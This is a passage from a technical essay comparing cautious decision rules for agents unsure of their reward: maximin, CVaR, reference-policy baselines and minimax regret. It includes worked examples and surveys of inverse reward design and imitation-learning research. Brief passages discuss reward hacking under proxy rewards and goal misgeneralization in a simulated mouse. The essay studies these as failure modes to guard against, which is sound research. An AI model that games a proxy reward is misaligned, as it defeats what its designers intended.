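| No comparability | Jᵢ → aᵢJᵢ + bᵢ | Separate scales, any offsets | Fails | Fails | Fails |

If the shaping is unknown, the fourth row applies, with bᵢ = −cᵢ, and only weighted sums such as the posterior mean are safe. Maximin requires comparable levels, and CVaR requires both comparable levels and comparable differences.

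The first row corresponds to money. According to Nebel (2024), the strongest plausible scale for welfare is one on which ratios between people are meaningful. Maximin does not require a scale this strong, since adding the same b to every hypothesis leaves its choice unchanged. A natural zero helps only because all the hypotheses share it, and any other shared point would work as well.

The hypotheses may not have the same type of scale. Hedden and Nebel (2024) raise this problem for concepts with several dimensions, where the dimensions take the place of people. A robot might have one hypothesis about repair bills and another about how much its owner dislikes noise. Repair bills have a natural zero, but dislike of noise probably doesn't.

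It would be convenient to have a cautious rule that ignores offsets. An old result in decision theory shows how much one would have to give up. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied rules for choosing without probabilities, and Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, sets out the axioms and connects them to social choice by treating each possible state of the world as a person. One axiom, column linearity, says that adding a constant to every option's value in one state must not change the choice. This is exactly invariance to offsets. Suppose that a rule satisfies it and three further conditions:

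- It ranks the options consistently, whatever else is available.
- It prefers an option that is better in every state.
- It ignores the labels of the states.

The rule must then rank options by the plain sum of their values.

The proof is short for two hypotheses. One policy is worth 10 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, and another is worth 5 under both. Subtracting 5 from both policies' values under the first hypothesis leaves one policy with 5 and 0 and the other with 0 and 5. These differ only in the labels of the hypotheses, so the rule must be indifferent between them, and by column linearity it was indifferent before the subtraction. The same argument shows that any two policies with equal sums tie. If one policy has a higher sum than another, lowering its value under both hypotheses until the sums match gives a third policy that ties with the lower-sum one. The higher-sum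 policy beats this third policy because it is better under both hypotheses, so it also beats the lower-sum one. For 2,000 equally likely posterior samples, the sum is 2,000 times the posterior mean, so the rule ranks policies by their posterior mean and no caution remains.

Anyone who wants maximin therefore has to reject column linearity. Puppe and Schlag (2006) readily reject it in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, remarking that it has "little intuitive appeal". That seems fair if the numbers describe real outcomes. Losing another thousand pounds matters more to someone already close to bankruptcy, so there is no obvious reason why a loss common to all options should leave a cautious choice unchanged.

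### When evidence could establish a level

Besides demonstrations, Huang and colleagues' agent can use the observation that a particular policy's return lies above or below some threshold. Such a threshold observation can rule out a shaped copy of a reward.

An exact measurement of one policy's return would give the surviving hypotheses a common reference point, since they must all agree on that return. It may also rule out some hypotheses. For example, if route A earned 10, the original R₂ must be wrong, because it gives A a return of 0.

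An approximate measurement can work almost as well as an exact one. If each hypothesis's level is off by at most δ, each policy's worst case is also off by at most δ, so a policy whose worst case leads by more than 2δ still ranks first. In the earlier example, the safe route leads A and B by 6, so it would still rank first among single routes with any error below 3.

Comparing reward levels directly is difficult because someone has to observe the return itself. Accounts, damage reports and counts of failed tasks provide such observations. A rating of 7 out of 10 does so only if the designer would use the scale the same way under every hypothesis, and the ratings alone can't confirm that.

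When there is no such evidence, the limits of the hypothesis set may fix the levels instead. Huang and colleagues restrict each feature's reward weight to between −1 and 1, "without loss of generality". Imagine a gridworld in which every cell has exactly one type of terrain and the run never ends. A reward of −1 for every terrain fits any demonstration, because all policies are equally good under it. It also gives every policy the lowest value that the limits allow, so every policy has the same worst case and maximin can't choose between them. (If runs end at a goal, this reward makes long routes costly, and a demonstration with a large enough detour would rule it out.)

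### Hypotheses that are low for every policy

If one hypothesis is lower than all the others for every policy, a maximin agent chooses by that hypothesis alone. This can be what the designer wants. In the garden with only R₁ and R₂, R₂ is never higher than R₁, so the agent maximizes R₂. The two hypotheses differ only for policies that cross the lawn, and a designer who worries about lawns would want the agent to use R₂. It is worrying, though, when the lowest hypothesis is low whatever the agent does.

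Puppe and Schlag examine a case in which one option yields 0 in a bad state and 20 in a good one, while another yields 1 and 10. Maximin selects the second, giving up 10 in the good state to gain 1 in the bad one. If every option yields either 0 or 1 in the bad state and at least 10 in the good one, the good state never affects the choice.

They prove that Milnor's axioms for maximin, with one addition, single it out only if the ranges of possible payoffs overlap, meaning the best payoff in each state is higher than the worst in every other. Without overlap, an agent can satisfy the same axioms while ignoring the bad states and maximising its lowest payoff in the good ones. The axioms then give no reason to choose according to the low-reward hypothesis. A designer could check for overlap before using maximin, although offsets can create or remove it.

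Defenders of absolute comparison can reply that a guarantee is meant to protect against the worst situation. If the bad state is a recession and the firm has almost nothing left, 1 may be worth more to it than 10 in a boom. Defenders can also exclude far-fetched hypotheses, or use CVaR, which limits the weight of an unlikely hypothesis however low its rewards are.

A second axiom that Puppe and Schlag discuss makes the reply harder to defend. They replace column linearity with independence, which concerns risks that the agent cannot affect. Suppose there is an even chance that the agent in the three-route example never gets to act, and the outcome is then worth −16 under R₁ and 0 under R₂. On average, A is then worth −3 under R₁ and 0 under R₂, and the safe route is worth −5 and 3. A maximin agent therefore plans to take A. If it then learns that it can act, it faces the original problem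 and prefers the safe route. Independence forbids such reversals. Maximin satisfies only a weaker version, which applies only when the unavoidable outcome is equally good under every hypothesis.

A defender of this view can accept the reversal. If the loss of 16 is a real possibility under R₁, an agent guarding against the worst overall result has a reason to compensate for it where it can. That reason disappears if the loss comes from a potential function, and an agent that learned its rewards from demonstrations has no evidence to tell the two cases apart.

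## The view that values must be measured against a reference policy

Another response is that the zero point of a reward function is arbitrary, so a hypothesis only determines how much better or worse one policy is than another. On this view, the agent should fix a reference policy, subtract that policy's value from the value of each candidate policy under each hypothesis, and apply the worst-case comparison to the differences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue for this in the appendix to their paper, because rewards "are not absolute, they are relative".

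The problem arose in "Inverse Reward Design" during planning for the lava robot. The planner sampled weight vectors from the posterior and searched for the trajectory with the highest return under the worst of them. A constant shift in the training features does not change the posterior, because it multiplies the unnormalised likelihood and the normalising constant Z(w) by the same factor. A weight vector therefore does not become more probable by raising the return of every trajectory equally. The planner has no normalising constant, so a constant shift in the features it uses can change its worst-case choice.

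Their example has two actions with features φ₁ and φ₂. Suppose φ₁ = (1, 0), φ₂ = (0, 1), and the posterior contains the weight vectors (5, 1) and (2, 3). The first action is worth 5 and 2 under the two vectors and the second is worth 1 and 3, so maximin picks the first. Subtracting φ₂ from both sets of features makes the first action worth 4 and −1 and the second worth 0 under both vectors, so maximin picks the second. In general, this subtraction makes the agent take the second action unless every weight vector prefers the first. Subtracting φ₁ has the opposite effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call such behaviour undesirable because the zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary.

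The proposed remedy, measuring values against a reference policy, is the same kind of subtraction, except that the designer deliberately chooses the zero point. If the designer makes the second action the reference, the agent will again refuse the first action unless it scores higher under every weight vector.

### Why shaping cancels

Let π_ref be the reference policy, and score each policy by Jᵢ(π) − Jᵢ(π_ref). Shaping hypothesis i with the potential Φᵢ turns this score into

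[Jᵢ(π) − E Φᵢ(s₀)] − [Jᵢ(π_ref) − E Φᵢ(s₀)] = Jᵢ(π) − Jᵢ(π_ref).

The potential drops out under every hypothesis, so it cannot affect maximin, CVaR or any other rule that uses only these scores.

The cancellation requires both policies to have the same start distribution. If the reference starts elsewhere, its average start potential minus that of π remains in the score. The discount factor must also match. If someone computes the reference's value with a discount factor δ while the shaping uses γ, shaping changes the return of a reference trajectory by

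−Φᵢ(s₀) + (γ − δ)[Φᵢ(s₁) + δΦᵢ(s₂) + δ²Φᵢ(s₃) + …],

which depends on the states that the reference visits. Endings matter for a similar reason: a recording of the reference that stops after n steps keeps a term γⁿΦᵢ(sₙ), which an infinite run would not have.

Subtracting the reference policy's value does not put the reward hypotheses on a common scale, so the agent still needs some reason to treat a loss of 1 under R₁ as equal to a loss of 1 under R₂.

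Offsets don't affect how relative maximin ranks policies, so it satisfies column linearity. Milnor's result still doesn't force it to rank policies by the plain sum of their values, because its ranking of two policies depends on a third, the reference, whereas Milnor's rule must rank them the same way whatever else is available. Two policies whose values are the same except swapped between two hypotheses need not tie, because swapping the hypotheses' labels also swaps the reference's values.

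In the three-route example, the scores come out the same with or without the potential of 8 on R₁:

| Route | Values (R₁, R₂) | Values with R₁ shaped | Relative to S | Relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0 | 2, 0 | 4, −6 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 10 | −8, 10 | −6, 4 | −10, 10 |
| S | 6, 6 | −2, 6 | 0, 0 | −4, 6 |

Maximin picks whichever of S and A is the reference, as it does with an anchor action. If R₂ is correct, the agent with reference A incurs the same loss of 6 that the hidden shaping caused, but the designer can at least see where this loss comes from.

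By the earlier Pareto proof, a weakly Pareto-optimal reference is always maximin-optimal relative to itself. The agent can improve on a reference only if some policy does better under every hypothesis. For example, S improves on a coin toss between A and B by 1 under both hypotheses. A reference that takes A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1 is worth 9 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second. The agent's best policy is then to take A with probability 0.8 and S with probability 0.2, which gains 0.2 under both.

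### Three reference points for the lava robot

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three ways to set the zero, and shaping cancels under different conditions in each.

One method is to shift all features so that the initial state's features are zero. The robot then tends to stay where it is when its reward estimates vary widely. Over an infinite horizon, the shift subtracts kᵢ/(1 − γ) from every policy's value, where kᵢ is the reward that hypothesis i gives for a step in the initial state. Shaping subtracts Φᵢ(s₀) from every value, so the shift removes the effect of shaping only if shaping also subtracts (1 − γ)Φᵢ(s₀) from kᵢ. This happens if kᵢ is the reward for waiting in s₀, since the shaping term for that transition is γΦᵢ(s₀) − Φᵢ(s₀). The amount subtracted by the shift is then the value of an actual policy, which is to wait in s₀ forever.

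In the garden, for example, a potential of −5 at the gate raised the values under R₂ to 9 for the lawn and 13.1 for the path, and the robot crossed the lawn. Waiting at the gate earns 0.5 a step under the shaped reward, or 5 in total. Subtracting this 5 from both values restores the original 4 and 8.1, and the robot takes the path.

If kᵢ is instead the reward for a step from s₀ to another state s′, shaping changes it by γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s₀), which is the right amount only when the two potentials are equal. In the three-route example, every route goes straight to a state with potential 0, so a designer could record the shaping as a feature of s₀ worth −8. Shifting all features to make this one zero adds 8 to every step forever. With γ = 0.9, that adds 80 in total, although the shaping removed only 8. Every route's value under R₁ is now 72 too high, so R₂ becomes the worst case for all of them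 and the agent takes B, which it would not have chosen under either the original or the shaped rewards.

Another baseline uses the average feature counts of the behaviour that the written reward produced in training, which amounts to running a reference policy in the training environment. Shaping cancels if the start states have the same average potential in the training and new environments, and if both runs end in the same way. If a robot starts from an unfamiliar place, part of the shaping offset can therefore remain.

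The remaining baseline is the log normaliser of the maximum-entropy trajectory distribution:

cᵢ = log ∫ exp(wᵢ·φ(ξ)) dξ,

where ξ ranges over trajectories. Subtracting cᵢ from a trajectory's return leaves the log-probability that a softmax demonstrator with weights wᵢ would follow that trajectory. With one start state, shaping lowers every return by Φᵢ(s₀), so it lowers cᵢ by the same amount and cancels. With several start states, the integral mixes different potentials, and the cancellation requires a separate normaliser for each start.

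In the three-route example, the normaliser is about 10.02 under both original rewards. Subtracting it therefore leaves S as the maximin choice, even if R₁ is shaped. But the normaliser depends on the number of trajectories. If route A were split into 419 versions with identical rewards, as a finer map of the same garden could do, the normaliser for R₁ would rise by about 6, enough for the agent to prefer A to S.

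Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the baselines before their main experiment to choose a planning method. In one setting, lava was missing from training. In the other, two sensors gave matching readings in training but conflicting readings for lava. Training feature counts worked best as the baseline, though the choice of baseline mattered less than whether the planner took the minimum at each step or over the whole trajectory. They attribute the result to the similarity between the training and test maps, which meant the robot could usually take a route like those it knew. In their main experiment, lava covered only 5 per cent of the test map, and the rest kept the training ratio of dirt to grass. They expect the right baseline to be "situational".

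This is modest evidence for training counts, since another baseline could have done better on a map full of new terrain. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), a later extension of the method, mentions a reference point as one option but plans with either the lowest reward in each state or a penalty on variance.

### Measuring an apprentice against an expert

The idea is older than *Inverse Reward Design*. In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, described imitation as a game in which an apprentice picks a policy and an adversary picks the reward. The apprentice maximises

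min over w of [w·μ(π) − w·μ_E],

where μ(π) lists the policy's expected discounted feature totals and μ_E lists the expert's. The weights w must be non-negative and sum to 1, so the designer has to know for each feature whether more of it is good or bad.

The apprentice can always guarantee a score of at least 0. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the guarantee would be the same if the adversary had to reveal w first. The apprentice could then play an optimal policy for that w, which does at least as well as the expert. If some policy collects more of every feature than the expert does, the guarantee is above 0. An earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng tried to match the expert's feature totals instead, which keeps the apprentice's performance close to the expert's even when the expert does badly.

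Syed and Schapire compared the two algorithms on a simulated three-lane highway, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast, ignored collisions and had 1.1 of them per second. The matching algorithm reproduced this rate, while the game-playing algorithm drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. A deliberately bad expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. It had 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. The matching algorithm reproduced both rates, but the game-playing algorithm drove at medium speed and had no collisions or off-road events.

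*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as showing that an apprentice's policy might outperform the human's. But the gain came from knowing the sign of each feature. When Syed and Schapire removed the expert by setting μ_E to zero, which turns the objective into absolute maximin, the apprentice again drove at medium speed without colliding or going off-road.

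When a feature's sign is uncertain, they recommend including both the feature and its negative. If the designer does this for all features, any departure from the expert's totals is a loss under some reward. The best guarantee then falls to exactly 0, and the apprentice copies the expert.

### Replacing the adversary with a posterior

An adversary that can choose any weights can pick a reward that contradicts the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues instead sample rewards from a posterior and replace the minimum with CVaR, which is less conservative. Their method, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), has two forms. The absolute form applies CVaR to Jᵢ(π), and the relative form applies it to Jᵢ(π) − Jᵢ(π_E), where π_E is the demonstrator's policy. They call the relative form "baseline regret", although it compares the agent with the demonstrator rather than the best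 policy. Solving the linear program for the absolute form took about two minutes on a laptop for a grid of 3,600 cells.

The factory example had no demonstrator, so it used the absolute form. The two forms disagreed on the grid of red and white cells, where only the policy from the absolute form took the shortcut through red. The demonstration on that grid ended at a terminal state in the bottom right corner and did not cover the top right cells. The posterior samples came from a model in which the demonstrator makes occasional mistakes, and each sampled weight vector had length 1.

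The absolute and relative worst-case comparisons can favour different paths. Suppose that a detour crosses six white cells, and a shortcut crosses three white cells and one red. Under one reward sample, the penalty is 1 for a red cell and 0 for a white cell. Under another, it is 0.7 for either. Ignoring discounting, the detour's total penalties are 0 and 4.2 and the shortcut's are 1 and 2.8, so the absolute worst case favours the shortcut. Now suppose the reference is a demonstration that crosses five white cells, with total penalties of 0 and 3.5. Subtracting each path's penalties from the demonstration's gives scores of 0 and −0.7 for the detour and −1 and 0.7 for the shortcut, so the relative worst case favours the detour. Samples that penalise every cell heavily dominate the absolute comparison, but those penalties largely cancel in the relative comparison because the demonstration incurs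 them too.

Brown and colleagues also plotted each policy's returns across the posterior. The absolute policy had the flatter distribution, while the relative policy stayed closer to the demonstrator's returns and had the better tail when measured against them, so each did well by its own standard. As they gave more weight to the posterior mean, the relative policy took more shortcuts, and with all the weight on the mean the two forms are the same. They deliberately left the true reward unspecified, so the experiment doesn't establish which choice was right. The demonstration also doesn't visit the cells where the choice arises. If the agent starts in one of those cells, subtracting the demonstration's value may not cancel the shaping, because the agent's start state and the demonstration's can have different potentials.

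A successor extends the method to continuous states and actions and to unknown transitions. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, improve a policy in small steps in the direction

Σᵢ pᵢ [λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) × 1{Jᵢ(π) − Jᵢ(π_E) ≤ σ}] ∇Jᵢ(π),

where λ is the weight on the mean, σ is the cut-off of the tail, and the indicator 1{…} equals 1 for hypotheses in the tail and 0 for the rest. The demonstrator's value has disappeared from the gradient ∇Jᵢ(π), since the agent's policy doesn't affect it. It survives only in the indicator, so the whole effect of a reference is to decide which hypotheses count as the worst.

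Their experiments all use the absolute form. In one, a simulated robot had to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border, after seeing three pairs of demonstrations with a preference in each pair. It collected 8.4 pieces per episode, against 3.4 for the best of five rivals, and spent 0.1 steps in the border, against at least 1.2. In a task with a robot arm, it spent 102 of 200 steps at the target and 1.7 in a region of unknown cost. Optimising the posterior mean gave 94.5 and 13.5. In the Atari game Boxing it scored 23.9, and no rival averaged more than 1.7. (For the rubbish task and Boxing, Javed and colleagues report the best value of λ.)

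Absolute comparison does well in these three tasks, where the hypotheses give weights to two or three yes-or-no features, such as being in the border, so zero has a natural meaning. In a fourth experiment, zero has no such meaning. A cart on a track earns b times its position at each step, where b lies between −1 and 0.2 and the centre of the track is position 0. The robust solution is to stay at the centre, which earns 0 whatever b is. If the researchers had measured position from the left end, the robust solution would be to go to that end instead, at least in runs of fixed length. An agent that takes staying at the centre as its reference chooses the centre with either origin.

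### Imitation and poor references

Critics of reference policies can object that they reward imitation. Javed and colleagues explain how this arises. For rewards that are linear in features, the score is

Jᵢ(π) − Jᵢ(π_E) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ [μⱼ(π) − μⱼ(π_E)],

where wᵢⱼ is the weight of feature j under hypothesis i. If the agent meets a feature exactly as often as the demonstrator did, uncertainty about its weight contributes no risk. Any difference in either direction does.

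The objection is strongest for features that the demonstrator never encountered. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious robot avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. A reference policy that never touches gold or lava gives the robot no reason to investigate them.

*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) proves a similar result for choosing treatments when hidden factors may have distorted the data. If the plausible effects of a treatment range from harmful to helpful, the rule with the best guaranteed improvement over a baseline keeps the baseline decision. This is the two-action example again, with the baseline as the second action.

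Javed and colleagues reply that the agent can still beat the demonstrator. When the posterior leaves little doubt about which features are good or bad, the agent gains by encountering the good ones more often and the bad ones less often than the demonstrator did. It imitates only where the weights are uncertain. The highway experiment supports this reply, since the apprentice avoided the bad expert's collisions once the signs of the feature weights were known. CVaR also helps, because a hypothesis with little probability cannot by itself keep the agent from departing from the demonstrator's behavior. But the reply depends on the posterior being fairly certain about some features, and a few demonstrations from a poor expert may not be enough for that.

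*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) also avoids exact imitation, but does so by including in the objective a reward for exploring where the learner is uncertain. Its optimal policy differs from the expert's, whereas in earlier worst-case formulations the expert's policy was optimal and had zero loss. The exploration reward may help a learner improve, but it discourages caution.

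Absolute and relative maximin agree in the correlated-proxies method of Liu and colleagues, since all its candidate rewards have the same mean under the reference policy. They adopt a definition on which reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields a policy that does worse than the reference by the true reward. If the true reward is in their set and has standard deviation 1 under the reference, they prove that

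J(π) − J(π_ref) ≥ r·E_π[P] − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E_π[P]²),

where J here means average discounted reward per step. P is the proxy, rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference, r is its correlation with the true reward, and χ² measures how far the policy's visits to states and actions depart from the reference's. With r = 1 the bound is just the gain in the proxy. With r = 0 it is never above zero, so no policy has a guaranteed improvement. The theorem covers only policies that stay within what the reference does. For an action that the reference never takes, nothing limits how bad the worst reward may be.

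(For language models, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) likewise subtracts each reward estimate's average over the data before taking the minimum of an ensemble.)

Another worry is that the reference may be poor. Relative maximin guarantees that the agent does at least as well as the reference under every hypothesis, as long as the agent can follow the reference itself. This guarantee is useful to a factory with a satisfactory maintenance schedule, but if the schedule is already leading to bankruptcy, a small guaranteed improvement may not save the owner.

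But a bad reference doesn't always lead to a bad choice. Measured against a policy worth −100 under both R₁ and R₂, S still has the best worst case. A reference like A causes harm because it does well under one hypothesis and badly under the other, so the agent protects value under the first at the expense of the second. A designer can't solve this by looking for a reference that does equally well under every hypothesis, because unknown shaping makes comparisons of value levels across hypotheses meaningless. The designer needs some other reason to choose a particular reference, for instance that it is what would happen without the agent, or that the people affected have already accepted it.

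## The view that each hypothesis should be judged by regret

A designer with no good reason to prefer one fixed reference policy can use a different one under each hypothesis, namely the best policy under that hypothesis. A policy's shortfall from it is the policy's regret:

Regᵢ(π) = Jᵢ* − Jᵢ(π), where Jᵢ* = max over π′ of Jᵢ(π′).

(The "baseline regret" of Brown and colleagues measures the shortfall from a demonstrator instead.) Minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest regret across the hypotheses is smallest:

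min over π of maxᵢ Regᵢ(π).

### Why the offsets cancel

If shaping gives hypothesis i the offset cᵢ, it lowers the value of every policy by cᵢ, including the best one. The regret under the shaped hypothesis is

(Jᵢ* − cᵢ) − (Jᵢ(π) − cᵢ) = Jᵢ* − Jᵢ(π),

which is the regret before shaping. As with a fixed reference policy, both values must use the same start distribution and discount factor. The proof covers any rule that depends only on regrets, including the CVaR of regret.

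In the three-route example, the potential of 8 lowers the best value under R₁ from 10 to 2, and no regret changes:

| Route | Values before (R₁, R₂) | Values after (R₁, R₂) | Regrets, before and after | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0 | 2, 0 | 0, 10 | 10 |
| B | 0, 10 | −8, 10 | 10, 0 | 10 |
| S | 6, 6 | −2, 6 | 4, 4 | 4 |

Randomising doesn't help. With equal weights on the two hypotheses, the average regret is 5 for A, 5 for B and 4 for S, so no mixture can have a largest regret below 4.

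Minimax regret is maximin with the offsets Jᵢ*, so the policy it selects is always weakly Pareto-optimal. A designer could produce these offsets by shaping each hypothesis with its own optimal values as the potential. Minimax regret and maximin without offsets agree when all the best values are equal, as they are here before the shaping. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse the two rules, although they agree only in special cases.

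Policies can also be compared with the worst option instead of the best. *Maximin Safety* (2015) studies a rule that measures each option's margin over the worst one, and offsets cancel there too. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) averages regret over a posterior to compare environments. An agent that chooses its policy by minimizing average regret picks the one with the highest posterior mean return, so using regret changes the choice only if the agent is cautious.

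### The case for regret

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012; first presented in 2009) adopts minimax regret for designers who know only bounds on the rewards. Regan and Boutilier find maximin too conservative. Regret penalises a policy under a reward only if another policy would have done better under the same reward. It also guarantees that if the chosen policy's largest regret is δ, no other policy would have been better by more than δ, whichever reward is correct.

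Judging by regret deals with hypotheses under which the value is low whatever the agent does. In Puppe and Schlag's case, maximin gives up 10 in the good state to gain 1 in the bad one. The option it picks therefore has a maximum regret of 10 and the other option only 1, so minimax regret picks the other. But a bound on regret doesn't limit how low the value itself can be, so it doesn't protect an owner who would not survive a loss of two million.

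*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to training environments, with a known reward. In its example, a simulated mouse trains in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so it may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. An adversary that seeks high regret will move the cheese until the mouse learns the right goal. If the adversary seeks low value instead, it may pick mazes where no policy can get much reward, and the mouse can then keep the wrong goal.

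Regret also helps decide which questions to ask a user. Regan and Boutilier's procedure asks whether the reward for an action in a given state exceeds some number. It favours questions about rewards that are still very uncertain and that matter to the current policy or to the adversary's. In random problems with 50 unknown rewards, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. The intervals of possible rewards still had about 68 per cent of their original total length, so much of the remaining uncertainty had no effect on the choice of policy. In a simulated server-allocation task with 900 state-action pairs, the procedure asked about 12 per cent of the pairs, while a maximin version asked about 68 per cent.

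Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compare worst-case regret with worst-case value in training language models. An imagined adversary may alter the learned scores of the responses to a prompt, within a budget. Suppose that the budget lets every score be wrong by up to δ. As with the uncertainty sets around a trusted reward, the worst case for value then lowers every score by δ, so the model favours the top-scoring response as if it had no uncertainty. Subtracting δ everywhere does nothing to regret, so the adversary has to change the scores relative to one another. The worst-case regret is

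maxᵢ { rᵢ − Σⱼ πⱼrⱼ + 2δ(1 − πᵢ) },

where rᵢ is the learned score of response i and πᵢ its probability. For two responses with scores of 1 and 0 and δ = 2, minimax regret gives the first a probability of 5/8, while worst-case value gives it all the probability.

Their training algorithm uses a different budget, which limits the total change across responses. Its score peaked at 1.43 on a held-out "gold" reward that stands in for true quality, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, a common training method, and 0.79 for worst-case value.

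### What it costs to compute

If the list of reward hypotheses is finite and the transitions are known, the agent can find each Jᵢ* by ordinary planning, then solve a single linear program for the randomised policy with the smallest δ such that Jᵢ* − Jᵢ(π) ≤ δ for every hypothesis. In the garden, the lawn policy has regrets of 0 and 4.1 under the two hypotheses, and the path policy has regrets of 0.9 and 0, so a robot that can't randomise takes the path. One that can randomise crosses the lawn 18 per cent of the time, which reduces its largest regret from 0.9 to about 0.74.

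When the hypotheses fill a continuous region, such as all rewards within given bounds, the adversary chooses a reward and the best policy for it together. Xu and Mannor (2009) call the resulting gap parametric regret and prove that finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard in this case. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, prove that the problem is NP-hard even for a finite list of candidates if they may differ in their transitions as well as their rewards and the policy must be deterministic and memoryless. They also consider designers who will learn which candidate is correct shortly before deployment, and so can prepare several policies and choose among them then. In their benchmarks, going from one policy to two reduced regret the most, often to nearly zero. With the original three routes, preparing A and B would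 reduce it to exactly zero.

Regan and Boutilier's first method for continuous regions is constraint generation:

1. Start with a few pairs, each consisting of a reward and its best policy, and find the policy with the smallest largest regret against those pairs.
2. Search all the feasible rewards for the pair that gives this policy the most regret.
3. If that regret is no larger than the value from step 1, stop. Otherwise add the pair to the list and repeat.

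The search in step 2 is a mixed-integer program with a yes-or-no variable for each state-action pair, so the exact method is practical only for small problems. Letting those variables take fractional values is much faster, and in the reported tests the average error in minimax regret was well under 10 per cent. Maximin needs only a pair of linear programs at each step.

Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, speed up the search by listing the non-dominated policies, those optimal for at least one feasible reward. The adversary's policy is always on this list, so one small linear program per listed policy can replace the mixed-integer search. Solving these programs took roughly a tenth as long, not counting the time to build the list. The length of the list depends mainly on how many independent numbers define the reward.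 In problems with 64 states, increasing these from two to eight lengthened the list from about 2 policies to about 6,100 and raised the average time to build it from one second to 22 hours.

A partial list of policies can be enough. If, for every feasible reward, some listed policy comes within ε of the optimal value, the method returns a policy whose largest regret is within 2ε of the minimum. In problems with 256 states and six reward numbers, 500 policies brought the relative error below 2 per cent. Since full lists are usually too long, Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, add policies to the list and remove them as the user answers questions.

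*Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) uses maximin rather than regret partly for computational reasons. A policy's regret depends on the value of every other policy, so the planner can't work backwards one step at a time. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) makes a stepwise calculation possible by adding up how much worse each action is than the best one in the same state. The calculation is exact when the uncertainties at different steps are independent and approximate otherwise. When the agent compares raw rewards, letting a different hypothesis be the worst at each step can bring the shaping offsets back. This doesn't happen with the gaps between actions, because shaping doesn't change them.

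### Regret still depends on scale

Multiplying R₂ by 3 changes the regrets under it to 30 for A, 0 for B and 12 for S. B's largest regret, 10, is now the lowest of the three, so B replaces S as the choice. Yet the ranking of the routes under R₂ is unchanged, and a demonstrator who always acts optimally would behave the same way under either version of R₂.

Worst-case regret cannot distinguish between policies if nothing limits the scale of the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that the set of rewards that fit a demonstrator's behavior is unbounded, and that every policy has infinite worst-case regret over it. An existing method restricts each reward to between −1 and 1, but they object that the bias this introduces is unclear. Their own method plans with the average reward over a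 bounded set.

Limiting the size of rewards can also make the agent's choice depend on shaping again. Suppose a designer divides each hypothesis by its largest absolute reward before computing regret. For the original routes, this divides everything by 10, and the agent takes S. If R₁ has a potential of −20 at s₀, its rewards become 30, 20 and 26, so the designer divides them by 30. B's largest regret is then 0.33 and S's is 0.4, so the agent takes B. Dividing instead by the gap between the best and worst policy values would avoid this, because shaping leaves that gap unchanged. But it would give every hypothesis the same stakes, so one about scratched paint would count as much as one about injuries.

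### Regret depends on the menu

The best value Jᵢ* depends on which policies are available. Let the agent have a fourth route, D, worth 20 under R₁ and −10 under R₂:

| Route | Values (R₁, R₂) | Regrets with D available | Largest regret without D | Largest regret with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0 | 10, 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 0, 10 | 20, 0 | 10 | 20 |
| S | 6, 6 | 14, 4 | 4 | 14 |
| D | 20, −10 | 0, 20 | n/a | 20 |

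An agent that must choose a single route now switches from S to A, although it doesn't take D and the values of S and A are unchanged. D has raised J₁* from 10 to 20 and left J₂* alone, so it acts like an offset on R₁. (An agent that may randomise takes S two thirds of the time and D one third, so for that agent D is not an unused option.)

Decision theorists call this a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that adding a suitable option can turn any decision that is best in one scenario into the minimax-regret choice, which allows manipulation. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) observes a related problem, which is that a regret bound for one set of feasible outcomes generally doesn't hold for another. It estimates people's utility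 weights directly instead.

Defenders reply that only some added options can change the choice among the old ones. Minimax regret satisfies a weaker condition, the independence of never strictly optimal alternatives. Under this condition, a new option can't change that choice if, in every state, some old option is at least as good as the new one. *Maximin Safety* points out that this rules out the decoy effect, in which people find an option more attractive once a clearly inferior version of it is available. D is not such a decoy, since it is the best route under R₁.

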